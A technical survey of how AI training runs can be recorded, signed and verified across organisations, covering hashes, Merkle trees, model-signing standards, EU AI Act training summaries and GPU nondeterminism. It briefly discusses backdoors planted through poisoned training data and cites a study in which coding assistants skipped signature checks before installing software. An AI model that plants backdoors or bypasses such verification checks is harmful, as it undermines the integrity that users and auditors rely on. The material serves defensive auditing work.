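# A Shared Technical Layer for Auditable AI Training and Validation Across Organisations

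## What there is to check, and the basic tools for checking it

Auditable AI training means building and testing a model so that people outside the organisation can check how the work was done. A company that trains a large language model usually publishes some account of the kinds of text it used, roughly how much computing power the training took, and how the model scored on well-known tests. Outsiders mostly have to take that account on trust. A shared technical layer is a common set of formats, tools and services that several organisations use to record and check such work. With this layer, an auditor (the outside person, organisation or program that does the checking) would not have to learn a new system for every trainer (the organisation that trains a model and makes claims about it).

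### A training run and the claims about it

A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The trainer starts with data, such as a collection of documents, and code that divides the data into batches and feeds them to the model. The code needs settings, such as the batch size and how far to move the weights at each step. It also needs a random seed, the starting number from which the computer derives its "random" choices, including the initial weights and the order of the batches. Each training step takes one batch, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large run repeats this many times across thousands of chips. The code periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually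 of the optimiser's state (the running averages that shape the next update), so that the run can resume after a failure. When training ends, the trainer tests the final weights and publishes the scores.

Repeating a training run often does not produce the same model. Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that identical code and data can yield different weights from one run to the next. Even a trainer who releases everything has therefore not shown that the model came from what was released.

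Outsiders care about six claims in particular:

- that the trainer used a certain body of data;
- that the trainer did not use certain other data, such as pirated books or the questions of the test;
- that the training followed a stated procedure;
- that it took a stated amount of computing power;
- that the released weights came out of this run and no other;
- that the published test scores belong to these weights.

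Showing that a document was absent from the training data is harder than showing that it was present. To show presence, the trainer only has to produce the document and tie it to the training run. Showing absence requires a complete list of the training data and some assurance that nothing outside the list affected the weights.

Different people want different items on the list. Scientists comparing two training methods need to know the procedure and need the test questions kept out of the training data; Aguirre and Millet mention persistent concern that suppliers overtrain their models on the test sets. Customers have a more basic worry, that they may not be getting the model they pay for. An auditor may certify one model while the provider quietly serves another, and a customer who sees only the answers cannot tell. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed receipts for the answers of hosted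 models, treats the problem as urgent because of recent evidence about "shadow APIs", unofficial channels that sell access to well-known models.

Regulators ask mostly about data. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out a scoring sheet for such summaries. If a provider trained on synthetic data, for example, one criterion is whether the summary lists the models that generated it. The qualities scored include completeness and clarity, but a false summary can have both.

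Rival laboratories and states care about procedure and computing power because each wants to know that the other is keeping to an agreed limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a Prover, who states which code, data and checkpoints produced some weights, and a Verifier, who wants to check this. In one proposal from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator of a data centre gives the whole transcript of a run to a second data centre that both sides trust, which recomputes parts of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that training records could in principle show whether a trainer used reinforcement learning (training by reward) or trained a model to follow a particular published set of principles. The paper describes doing this without exposing the trainer's secrets as an open problem.

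### From ethics principles to verifiable claims

Much of this programme goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020), which took up a complaint about the ethics principles that AI companies had been publishing. The principles were not binding, and outsiders could not tell whether a company followed them. The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence and argument to count for or against them. It called for more evidence than was usual, though not mathematical certainty, and described ten mechanisms for supplying it, from outside audits to secure chips.

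Two of the ten mechanisms that Brundage and colleagues proposed bear directly on training runs. The first is audit trails, which are traceable logs of how people designed, built and operated a system. They took the flight recorder as their model and criticised the lack of any equivalent, or a standard for one, in AI. The second is precise measurement of computing power. An auditor who knows how much hardware a company owns, and how much a project reportedly used, can ask what the rest was doing, which is one of the few ways to detect a run that nobody reported. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification alone would not make developers responsible. OpenAI, where several of them worked, announced that it would look to adopt some of the mechanisms.

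Four years later Aguirre and Millet found that a developer still had no technical means of proving to another party how it had trained a model. By 2026 the difficulty of checking results had become urgent for ordinary research too, and coding agents had made it possible to measure the problem. That summer Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a 19-day contest in which 1,221 participants set agents to reproduce papers accepted at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, by Abubakar Abid, reports that the participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, from which the organisers had extracted 35,908 claims. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266 papers, about 12%, as fully reproduced. It rated at least one claim as falsified or contested in 23%.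 Many other cases stayed open because the authors had not released what a reader would need or because the test was too small.

The confirmed faults varied. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness, and another used a different loss function in its code than in its theory. Elsewhere, padding tokens (filler that brings texts to equal length) had distorted the evaluation. On review, some of the supposed refutations also turned out to be wrong.

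These percentages reflect the quality of the logbooks as much as that of the papers. Under the contest rules of Hugging Face (2026), an entrant could replace a paper's underlying model with a similar open one and still earn a full reproduction, provided the entrant documented the swap and the original model was not the paper's own contribution. Abid also counts 242 papers on which teams reached conflicting results. A reply in a forum thread started by the contestant ProCreations shows how that could happen. It describes a corollary that two entrants tested. ProCreations tried the exact endpoint that the corollary names and found that it fails there. The other entrant tested values inside the range, saw a miss near the boundary, and attributed it to slow convergence. The same judge, a language model, marked the corollary falsified in one logbook and verified in the other, each time based on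 the evidence in that logbook.

So "verified" in this contest means that a similar experiment gave a similar result. This does not establish whether the paper's numbers came from the run it describes. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues came closer to checking that in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They sampled 100 empirical papers from another leading conference and had an AI agent look for the code behind each result. Of the 100 papers, 87 had released code, but for only 8 papers, the agent found the code that produced every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and mismatches between the paper's description and the program. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect.

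Independent replication is practical only for small experiments. Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that readers can no longer rely on rerunning work they doubt, because there are too many papers and reruns take too much computing power. If readers cannot repeat the whole run, the trainer has to leave evidence that they can check with little computation.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

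Most such evidence relies on hashes. A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one weight among billions gives an entirely different string. Some files must share a SHA-256 hash, because there are more possible files than strings, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Blind search would take around 2^128 attempts.

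A trainer can use a hash to tie a statement to exact bytes, whereas a file name would be ambiguous. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes doing this for the data, the code, the software environment, the settings and seeds, the chips and drivers, and the times and logs of the run. Each claim includes the hash of the resulting model, so nobody can move the claim to a different model with the same name.

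Tan and colleagues also have the claims signed. The signer makes a digital signature by applying a secret key to the hash of a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature shows that the holder of the key signed the document and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the document is true. A trainer can still sign a false list of data, though it will be hard to disown the list afterwards.

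Sometimes a trainer wants to commit to a fact now and reveal it later, or reveal it only to an auditor. Publishing a plain hash doesn't keep the fact secret if it is short. Suppose the trainer publishes the hash of a 32-bit random seed. There are about 4.3 billion such seeds, and an outsider with one graphics card can hash them all in seconds and see which one matches. To prevent this, the trainer draws a long random string r, joins it to the secret m, and publishes the hash of the two together, c = H(r ‖ m), which is called a commitment. The commitment hides m because nobody can guess r, and it binds the trainer to m because finding another pair that gives the same c would mean breaking the hash function. To open the commitment, the trainer gives the auditor r and m, and the auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches c.

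Much of a commitment's usefulness depends on when it is made. If a trainer commits to every checkpoint of a run before learning which ones the auditor will inspect, it can't clean up just those checkpoints.

A run has far too many parts for an auditor to look at each one, so the trainer can use a Merkle tree to summarise them in a single hash. Take a run with 1,048,576 (2^20) batches, numbered from 0. The trainer hashes every batch, then joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. Each further round of pairing and hashing halves the number again, until one hash, called the root, remains after 20 rounds. The trainer publishes the root.

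Suppose an auditor asks whether batch 700,001 belongs to the run. The trainer supplies the batch and 20 hashes, the first of which is the hash of the neighbouring batch, 700,000. The auditor hashes batch 700,001, joins the two hashes in the right order and hashes the result, which gives value 350,000 one level up. The auditor then does the same with that value and the next supplied hash, its neighbour 350,001, and so on up the levels. After 20 steps the auditor has one hash and compares it with the published root. If they match, the batch was in the set and in that position, unless the trainer has found two inputs with the same hash. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, while the full list of batch hashes would take up about 34 million. Doubling the run to 2,097,152 batches adds one hash to the proof.

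Proving that an item is absent from the tree is harder than proving that it is present. The usual method is to sort the entries by their hashes, so that the trainer can show the two adjacent entries that the missing item would fall between. But somebody must first confirm that the trainer sorted the list correctly, and the test misses a document with even one comma changed, because its hash is different. The tree alone also cannot show that the training code read these batches and nothing else.

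Two further tools address that gap. The first is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. The auditor relies on the chip's maker and on the physical security of the machine. Brundage and colleagues noted that researchers had broken the assumptions behind some of these designs.

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation produced the stated result, without revealing anything else. Generating the proof takes far more computing than running the computation, which is why the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) listed scaling these proofs to modern models as an open question.

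### Four strengths of evidence

With these tools, the evidence for any of the six claims can have one of four strengths: stated, recorded, repeatable or proven. A stated claim rests only on the trainer's word. Most published accounts of training data are only stated, including the summaries that European law requires, unless the provider adds supporting evidence.

A recorded claim is one that the trainer has fixed with hashes and signatures, so that any later change can be detected. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a small working example, limited to classification and prediction from tables and images. A verifier uploads a dataset, a model or a set of scores, and the service compares its hash with the one it recorded during training. An entry that was false when it was written will still pass every later check. AIBoMGen reduces this risk by running the training job and writing the record itself, so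 the engineer who submits the job doesn't write the record, but the verifier then has to trust whoever operates the service.

A claim is repeatable when others can do the work again and compare the results. The release of *Numbat* (2026), a machine-learning system written from scratch, includes its trained weights, a file listing every setting, and the scores. Anyone can regenerate the scores with standard tools, without using Numbat itself. *Numbat* also states that training started from random weights and used no one else's pretrained model. This claim has weaker support, because regenerating the scores does not confirm it. The strength of the evidence can therefore differ between claims in the same release.

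A proven claim comes with evidence that an auditor can check without trusting the trainer or repeating the work. A dishonest trainer could not have produced that evidence without breaking a named assumption about a hash function, a proof system or a chip. Aguirre and Millet describe this as a move "from declarative to provable". Their prototype, AICert, uses a security chip to link the weights from a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model) to the code and data used. It did not cover training from scratch, and no third party had audited it when they published it. They also list the absence of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, among the things a verifier could confirm, but acknowledge that the project does not yet detect poisoned data. A proof that certain data produced certain weights does not rule out a backdoor, because the proof is still valid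 if someone planted the backdoor in the data.

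## Training records: what they contain, how they are signed and logged

A recorded claim needs a list of what went into the model and a way to show later that nobody has altered the list. Engineers have good tools for detecting alterations, most of them taken from ordinary software, whose publishers have long signed programs and listed their components. Engineers agree much less about what a training record should contain.

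### What goes into the record

The most specific list comes from Tan and colleagues, whose six kinds of training claim break down as follows:

- data lineage: the datasets, their versions and hashes, and the rules by which the code sampled from them;
- code lineage: the training scripts, the configuration and the commit (the exact saved version of the code);
- environment: the versions of the software packages, and the hash of the container image, the bundle of system software and libraries in which the code ran;
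- settings: the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form;
- computing context: the type of chip and the versions of drivers and other tools, also hashed;
- run metadata: start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the hashes of the files that the run produced.

The sampling rules matter as much as the names of the datasets, because a trainer who lists a collection of legal texts may have shown the model each text once or fifty times. Hashing the computing context hides little unless the trainer uses a commitment, because current chips and driver versions are few enough to guess. The list leaves out the number of chips, so an auditor who knows the type of chip and the length of the run still cannot work out how much computing power it took.

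Tan and colleagues add six release claims, which tell a user how to handle the finished model safely. They cover the model's name and hash, its file format, any bundled custom code, the results of malware scans, a summary of basic tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access. Both sets of claims go to a "promotion gate", a program that every outside model must pass through before a company trains with it, fine-tunes it or deploys it.

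The gate first checks the file format and disallows unsafe loading, because some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run hidden code when loaded. It then verifies any signatures and provenance statements that came with the model and scans the software packages for malware. A company with its own security monitoring can add further signals, such as an attempt by the model's code to open a network connection. Depending on the company's policy, the gate then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and it writes a log entry in every case.

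Tan and colleagues work through a case in which a team downloads a checkpoint from a public hub (a website where people share models). The checkpoint has no signing identity and uses a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what would release it, which is either a safer format or a signature and a provenance record. If the checkpoint starts unexpected processes when the team loads it on an isolated machine, the gate can block it outright. Because missing evidence leads to quarantine, a strict gate would quarantine most of what is on public hubs today.

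Tan and colleagues' paper sets out a position and an evaluation plan but reports no results. They plan to measure the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. They also plan to count false alarms on clean models, because a gate that stopped everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

### The G7 minimum elements

Security agencies approached the problem through the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a program. When somebody finds a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products contain that library. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*, a joint document of seven national security agencies and the European Commission. It has 50 fields in seven clusters, which cover the SBOM itself, the AI system as a whole, and the system's models,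 datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

Each model has 13 fields: name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash, hash algorithm, general properties (such as architecture and size), inputs and outputs, training, licence, and external references. Each dataset has ten: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, the software used to create and maintain the dataset, and licence. The provenance field is fairly demanding, covering where the data came from, how the creator collected, filtered and labelled it, and how any synthetic data was generated.

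The SBOM for AI has only one field for training, and the suggested content is a link to documentation that names the types of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. There is no field for seeds, data order or the amount of computing power. The infrastructure cluster describes the hardware on which the system is deployed, which may be unrelated to the hardware used for training. The performance cluster covers security tests and operating figures such as uptime, so the benchmark scores that trainers advertise have no obvious place. This is reasonable in a document about cybersecurity, but a scientist could learn little from a completed SBOM for AI about how the model was made.

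Someone other than the model's producer can write the SBOM, and an author without access to the model file may enter the hash as "unknown". The working group includes a field for the author's digital signature. It states that the elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirement, standard or legislation. It also says that an SBOM for AI does not improve security unless companies connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

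### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Providers who release their weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risks.

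The documentation for the authorities is the fuller of the two accounts of training. *Annex XI*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, begins with the model's tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters, then covers the training data, computing power and energy used. The Commission can set methods for measuring computing power and energy, to achieve "comparable and verifiable documentation". The public sees none of this, because confidentiality rules protect whatever the authorities obtain.

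The public summary follows the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A provider names the large public datasets it used and describes the rest in prose. For scraped web pages, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content; small companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000. A provider must name a private dataset only if its use is already public. Providers give the total size of the data as one of three broad ranges and do not disclose the mix. The Commission says it set these limits to protect trade secrets. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a provider used any particular work.

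The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* found only five summaries in a January search. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 by 7 August. The lab graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. These grades rest on its own reading of the law, which providers may not share. Some gaps are clear, though. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, although each version contains different pages. No provider listed the websites it had crawled. Later that month, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First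 Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The lab also had trouble telling which models a summary covered. Google published one document for a whole family of models, and OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. A hash of the weights would identify the model in one line, but the template has no field for one.

The four lists compare as follows.

| Item | Tan and colleagues | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | EU technical documentation | EU public summary |
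|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | identifiers, hashes, sampling rules | ten fields, including hash and origin | type and origin | main datasets, top web domains |
| Code | scripts and commit | libraries and frameworks | description of the training process | no |
| Settings and seeds | yes, hashed | settings only, as an example | main design choices | no |
| Computing power | type of chip, start and end times | deployment hardware only | amount, training time, energy | no |
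| Test results | basic checks, with hashes | security and operating figures | yes | no |
| Hash of the weights | yes | yes, or "unknown" | no | no |

### Signing the record

Once a trainer has a finished model and a training record, it can bind them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes the format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has adopted for this.

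A model usually comes as a folder containing weights in several pieces, a configuration file and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units the model reads. The signing program hashes every file and lists the names and hashes in a manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that the trainer should sign this manifest rather than each file, because with separate signatures a user could combine the current weights with an old configuration file and find both signatures valid. Since the manifest has a hash for each file, a user who needs only some of the files can still check only those. For very large files, the program can hash portions in parallel.

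The program then writes the manifest as a statement in in-toto, an open standard for claims about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists the files' names and hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about those files. The reader's software uses a label for the predicate's type to interpret it. The predicate can be short, or it can hold all six training claims that Tan and colleagues list. Maruseac and colleagues describe richer metadata, such as data sources and hardware, as future work, so today's signatures mostly cover the file list.

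Next, the program puts the statement in an envelope and signs it together with a label for its content type, so that nobody can pass off one kind of signed document as another. The publisher may sign with an ordinary key that it keeps for years, but a thief who copies such a key can sign anything in the publisher's name.

*Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, recommends a way to sign models without long-lived keys. The developer or the training job proves its identity through a login service and receives a token. The signing program makes a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity for a few minutes, long enough to sign one model. After signing, the program deletes the private key so that no one can steal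 it later, though an attacker who takes over the login account can still sign as its owner.

Finally, the program sends the signature and the certificate to a public log and receives a proof that the log contains them. It packs everything into one small file, the bundle, which is distributed with the model and does not change the model's own files.

When a user downloads the model, their program checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and names the identity the user expected. It also checks that the log contains the entry and received it while the certificate was valid. It then verifies the signature, recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares each with the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends running these checks straight after the download and again just before loading the model, since somebody could alter the files in between.

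### Transparency logs

The log's timestamp shows that a signature existed while its certificate was valid. This matters because certificates expire within minutes, while users may verify a model years later. Log entries are also public, so a company that monitors the log will see if an insider signs a rogue model in its name.

Both uses require that the operator cannot delete or change old entries unnoticed. The log is a Merkle tree, and the operator regularly signs and publishes its root. Suppose the log has four entries and an outsider has kept the root, R4. Two entries later, the operator publishes a new root, R6, which should be the hash of R4 joined to the hash that covers entries five and six. The outsider asks for the second hash, joins it to the stored R4, hashes the pair and compares the result with R6. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, their root would no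 longer be R4 and the comparison would fail. Even with millions of entries, the proof takes only a few dozen hashes.

An operator could still cheat by keeping two logs, showing one to the victim and the other to everyone else. Each log would pass the test by itself. To catch this, people who see different copies have to compare roots, and if nobody does, the log adds little beyond a timestamp.

A public log also shows anyone that a certain account at a certain company signed a model on a certain day, even if the company has not announced the model. Maruseac and colleagues allow for private Sigstore instances, which avoid this disclosure. But outsiders can't monitor a private log, so the company gives up the part of the evidence that did not depend on its own honesty.

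### Records of how a model was made

Signing protects a model after publication. For protection while the model is being made, Sigstore's repository for models points to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). The platform that builds a program writes the provenance statement, rather than the programmer who ordered the build. This in-toto statement lists the platform, the kind of build, the programmer's chosen parameters, and the inputs with their hashes. At build level 1 the statement only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted platform generates and signs it. At level 3 the platform also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code, so that a programmer cannot forge the statement from inside the build.

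A training job resembles a build, with datasets as inputs and weights as output, but SLSA's protection carries over badly to training. That protection depends on separating whoever orders the build from whoever records it. A company that trains on its own cluster does both, so the platform's signature adds little to the company's word. Up to and including level 3, SLSA also requires only a best effort to list all the inputs. That gap is tolerable for a program, but the list of inputs is much of what outsiders want to know about a model. Tan and colleagues similarly criticise SLSA and Sigstore for largely overlooking data lineage and how one model develops from another.

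C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, has focused more on data. It developed signed records for photographs and videos, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies them to datasets and models. A record lists "ingredients", each with its location and hash. A dataset of many files gets a top-level record that lists them, with separate entries for the training, test and evaluation parts. Text datasets cannot hold an embedded record, so the publisher keeps it in a separate "sidecar" file.

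A model's record can list its dataset as an ingredient. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data. C2PA also recommends a record for each intermediate checkpoint, with the previous checkpoint and the dataset as its ingredients. A reader can then trace two sibling models back to the checkpoint they share, and an auditor would have a fixed start and end point for each stretch of the run. But the ingredients alone do not show what happened in between. C2PA leaves the settings, training tools and security of the training environment to future guidance.

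*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linking all the stages in one chain. The trainer signs the Merkle root of the training documents, and the signed record for the weights contains the hash of that data record. Another record covers any quantised version (a compressed copy with less precise weights) and gives the size of the error in each layer. A further record ties the weights to a particular server, which signs each answer. A customer could follow the hashes from an answer back to the training data.

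Sharif's document is an Internet-Draft, submitted by one person to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft. The "Standards Track" label on its first page gives the author's aim, but the draft is not a standard. It was due to expire on 2 October 2026, and the IETF's notice allows people to cite drafts only as "work in progress". The first link in the chain is also weak, because a Merkle root cannot show that the training code read the documents. Sharif's sample record offers only the word "true" as assurance that every document is licensed.

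### An example record

Suppose an invented company, Marlow, trains an invented model, Heron, and signs the following record. The hashes are shortened.

```
SUBJECT
  heron-weights-1    sha256 4be1...07
  heron-weights-2    sha256 c920...5a
  heron-config       sha256 17d8...e3

PREDICATE TYPE       training record, version 1

PREDICATE
  data               web-2025-10, Merkle root 88f3...1c, read once
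                     legal-texts, Merkle root 0a6d...92, read four times
  code               commit 5d0a...b8
  environment        container image sha256 e2f7...40
  settings           commitment 7c31...ad
  computing          512 chips; type and drivers: commitment 93be...66
  run                2 March 2026, 08:00, to 19 March 2026, 13:40
                     log file sha256 b15c...f9

ADDED BY SIGNING
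  identity           Marlow's account "training-job"
  certificate        valid 19 March 2026, 14:00 to 14:10
  log entry          19 March 2026, 14:02
```

Marlow keeps the settings and the type of chip secret behind commitments, and gives the datasets as Merkle roots.

Dana, a customer, downloads Heron from a hub. If someone at the hub has changed one weight, the first file no longer hashes to 4be1...07, and the check fails. If an impostor has replaced the whole model and signed the replacement, the hashes match and the signature is valid, but the signer's identity is not Marlow's. Dana's program detects this only if Dana has specified whose signature to require.

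An impostor without a signature might do better to delete the bundle. Heron would then look like any other unsigned model, and most models are unsigned. To notice, Dana would have to know that Marlow signs everything it releases. The impostor could also offer last year's version of Heron, which has a known flaw but a valid signature.

Suppose Marlow itself is dishonest and also trained Heron on the questions from a well-known test, but left that dataset out of the record. All of Dana's checks would still succeed.

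### How widely model hubs use signatures

NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC, has gone furthest in signing models. The Coalition for Secure AI reports that every NVIDIA model published there since March 2025 has carried an OpenSSF signature, so a missing signature on one of them is a warning sign. However, NVIDIA signs just before publication, and the Coalition warns that a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and signing. It recommends signing both when training ends and just before publication.

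OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype from Google's security team and Kaggle, a hub that Google owns. An author uploads a model as usual, and the hub signs it in the background under the author's account and displays it as "signed". OpenSSF concludes that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. But the hub signs the model only at upload, so the signature can't connect the files to a training run. OpenSSF also notes that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicates that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training.

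Records of training data are scarcer still. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and reports that only 136,890 of them (7.1%) declare any training dataset. About 30% name their base model. These declarations are tags on a web page, with no signature over the data.

Signatures help only if whoever installs the software checks them, and increasingly that is an AI agent. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) ran 2,114 trials in which coding assistants installed research software. The assistants opened the available SBOMs, signatures and similar material in 16 trials and verified them in none. It made no difference whether the material was valid or forged. Fable, the most expensive model in the study, opened nothing in 50 trials. The study suggests building the check into the harness, the program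 that runs the assistant, so that it happens at every installation whatever the model does. The trials covered software packages, not model weights, but a downloaded model needs the same kind of check.

### What a valid signature shows

Dana's successful check shows that somebody in control of Marlow's "training-job" account signed this record at about 14:02 on 19 March 2026, and that the record concerns exactly these files. The check identifies only the account, which anyone who controls it can use. It confirms when the record was signed, but the dates of the training run are Marlow's own statement. The signature applies only to the exact bytes of the files, so if Dana compresses Heron to fit a smaller machine, Dana would have to sign a new record for the result that names the original.

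A valid signature does not show that a record is true. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that users decide whether they trust the signer and, if they do, believe what a valid attestation contains. If a claim turns out to be false, they trust that signer less. This works for claims that users can test, such as whether a model runs on certain hardware. A false claim about training data may never be discovered, in which case the signer's reputation does not suffer.

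Signers can also make honest mistakes. In C2PA's sample records, the labels on two model files are swapped, so the XML topology file is labelled as binary and the binary parameters file as XML. A publisher could sign those entries unchanged, and the signature would verify.

Checking that a training record is complete is harder than checking that its entries are true. An auditor can test an entry by asking for the dataset behind a Merkle root and hashing it, but nothing in the record points to the dataset that Marlow left out. The record also does not rule out extra training after the logs end, or a change to the weights in the twenty minutes between the end of the run and the signature.

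The signature does prevent Marlow from changing its account later. If a former employee produces a storage log showing that the test questions went into the run, Marlow cannot claim that it had always listed them or that the list belonged to another model. It can publish a corrected record, but the log of signed records will show both versions and their dates. If an auditor asks for the training logs a year later, Marlow must hand over the file that hashes to b15c...f9 or admit that it can't.

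## Making a training run repeat bit for bit

An auditor who doubts Marlow's record of Heron could repeat the training with the listed data, code, settings and seeds. If the new weights had the hash that Marlow signed, the listed inputs would be enough to produce Heron, which would rule out a hidden dataset. But a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the hash, and ordinary training rarely repeats that exactly, so the hashes would usually differ even if Marlow was honest.

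The auditor could accept weights that match only approximately, but would have to choose a tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several studies that forged or defeated an earlier scheme of this kind. A tolerance can also hide a little extra data, and *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

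### Why the same recipe gives different weights

The first obstacle is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition even when the computer makes no mistake. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

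Real computers round in the same way but keep more digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of adding a millionth to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million. In 32-bit arithmetic the result is zero, but subtracting 100 million from itself first and then adding the millionth gives a millionth. Such errors are tiny, but each training step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so two runs that differ in one digit can drift apart.

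Training consists largely of long sums, and the order of addition can change in several places. One is inside the graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation. A GPU contains many small processors, each of which adds up its share of a sum and then adds the result to a shared total. Programs often use atomic additions for this, which means the processors update the total one at a time, in whatever order they finish. The same program on the same chip can therefore return different bits each time. Qiang and colleagues ran ten identical backward passes (the half of a training step that calculates how to adjust the weights). The largest deviation in the results averaged between 2.4 and 4.9 parts in ten thousand, depending on the type of model.

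The choice of kernel also affects whether a run repeats bit for bit. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a library may offer several for the same matrix multiplication that split up the sums differently. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library picks one by an undisclosed rule that depends on the size of the matrices. Other tools time several candidates and keep the fastest. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, worked out which of a kernel's settings affect the bits of its output. The number of threads affects them because it determines which numbers the kernel adds together first, while how far ahead the kernel loads its data has no effect.

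The third place is the network between chips. Trainers split a large run across many GPUs by dividing the batch, the weight matrices and long texts among them, all at once. Each kind of split leaves partial sums on different chips, which the communication library combines in an order that depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. A trainer who moves a run from two GPUs to four may therefore get different weights. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found this effect much stronger in the 4-bit number formats that trainers are adopting to save money. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens (words or pieces of words) in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

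Rhyner and colleagues distinguish three ways a training method's results can be the same: across repeated runs of one configuration, across different ways of splitting the work, and across chips from different makers. An auditor with a copy of the trainer's machines only needs repeated runs to match. An auditor with fewer GPUs also needs the results to match when the work is split differently, and one with another maker's chips needs them to match across makers.

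### The same result from the same machines

Fixing the random seeds is the easy part of making a training run repeat bit for bit. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats seeded runs and bitwise-deterministic runs as separate goals with separate settings. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has a deterministic mode that uses deterministic operations where they exist and stops with an error where they do not. Yang and colleagues note that this mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

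Often the trainer has to change several components by hand. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a user who wants to repeat a reinforcement-learning experiment exactly must remove the attention program FlashAttention-3, make the GPUs always use the same algorithm to combine their results, and forbid nondeterministic kernels.

Determinism has mainly slowed attention, the operation that relates each token in a text to the others. FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode in which the GPU's processors add to a shared total in a fixed order, so a processor that finishes early must wait its turn. Qiang and colleagues report that this lowers the speed of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9%.

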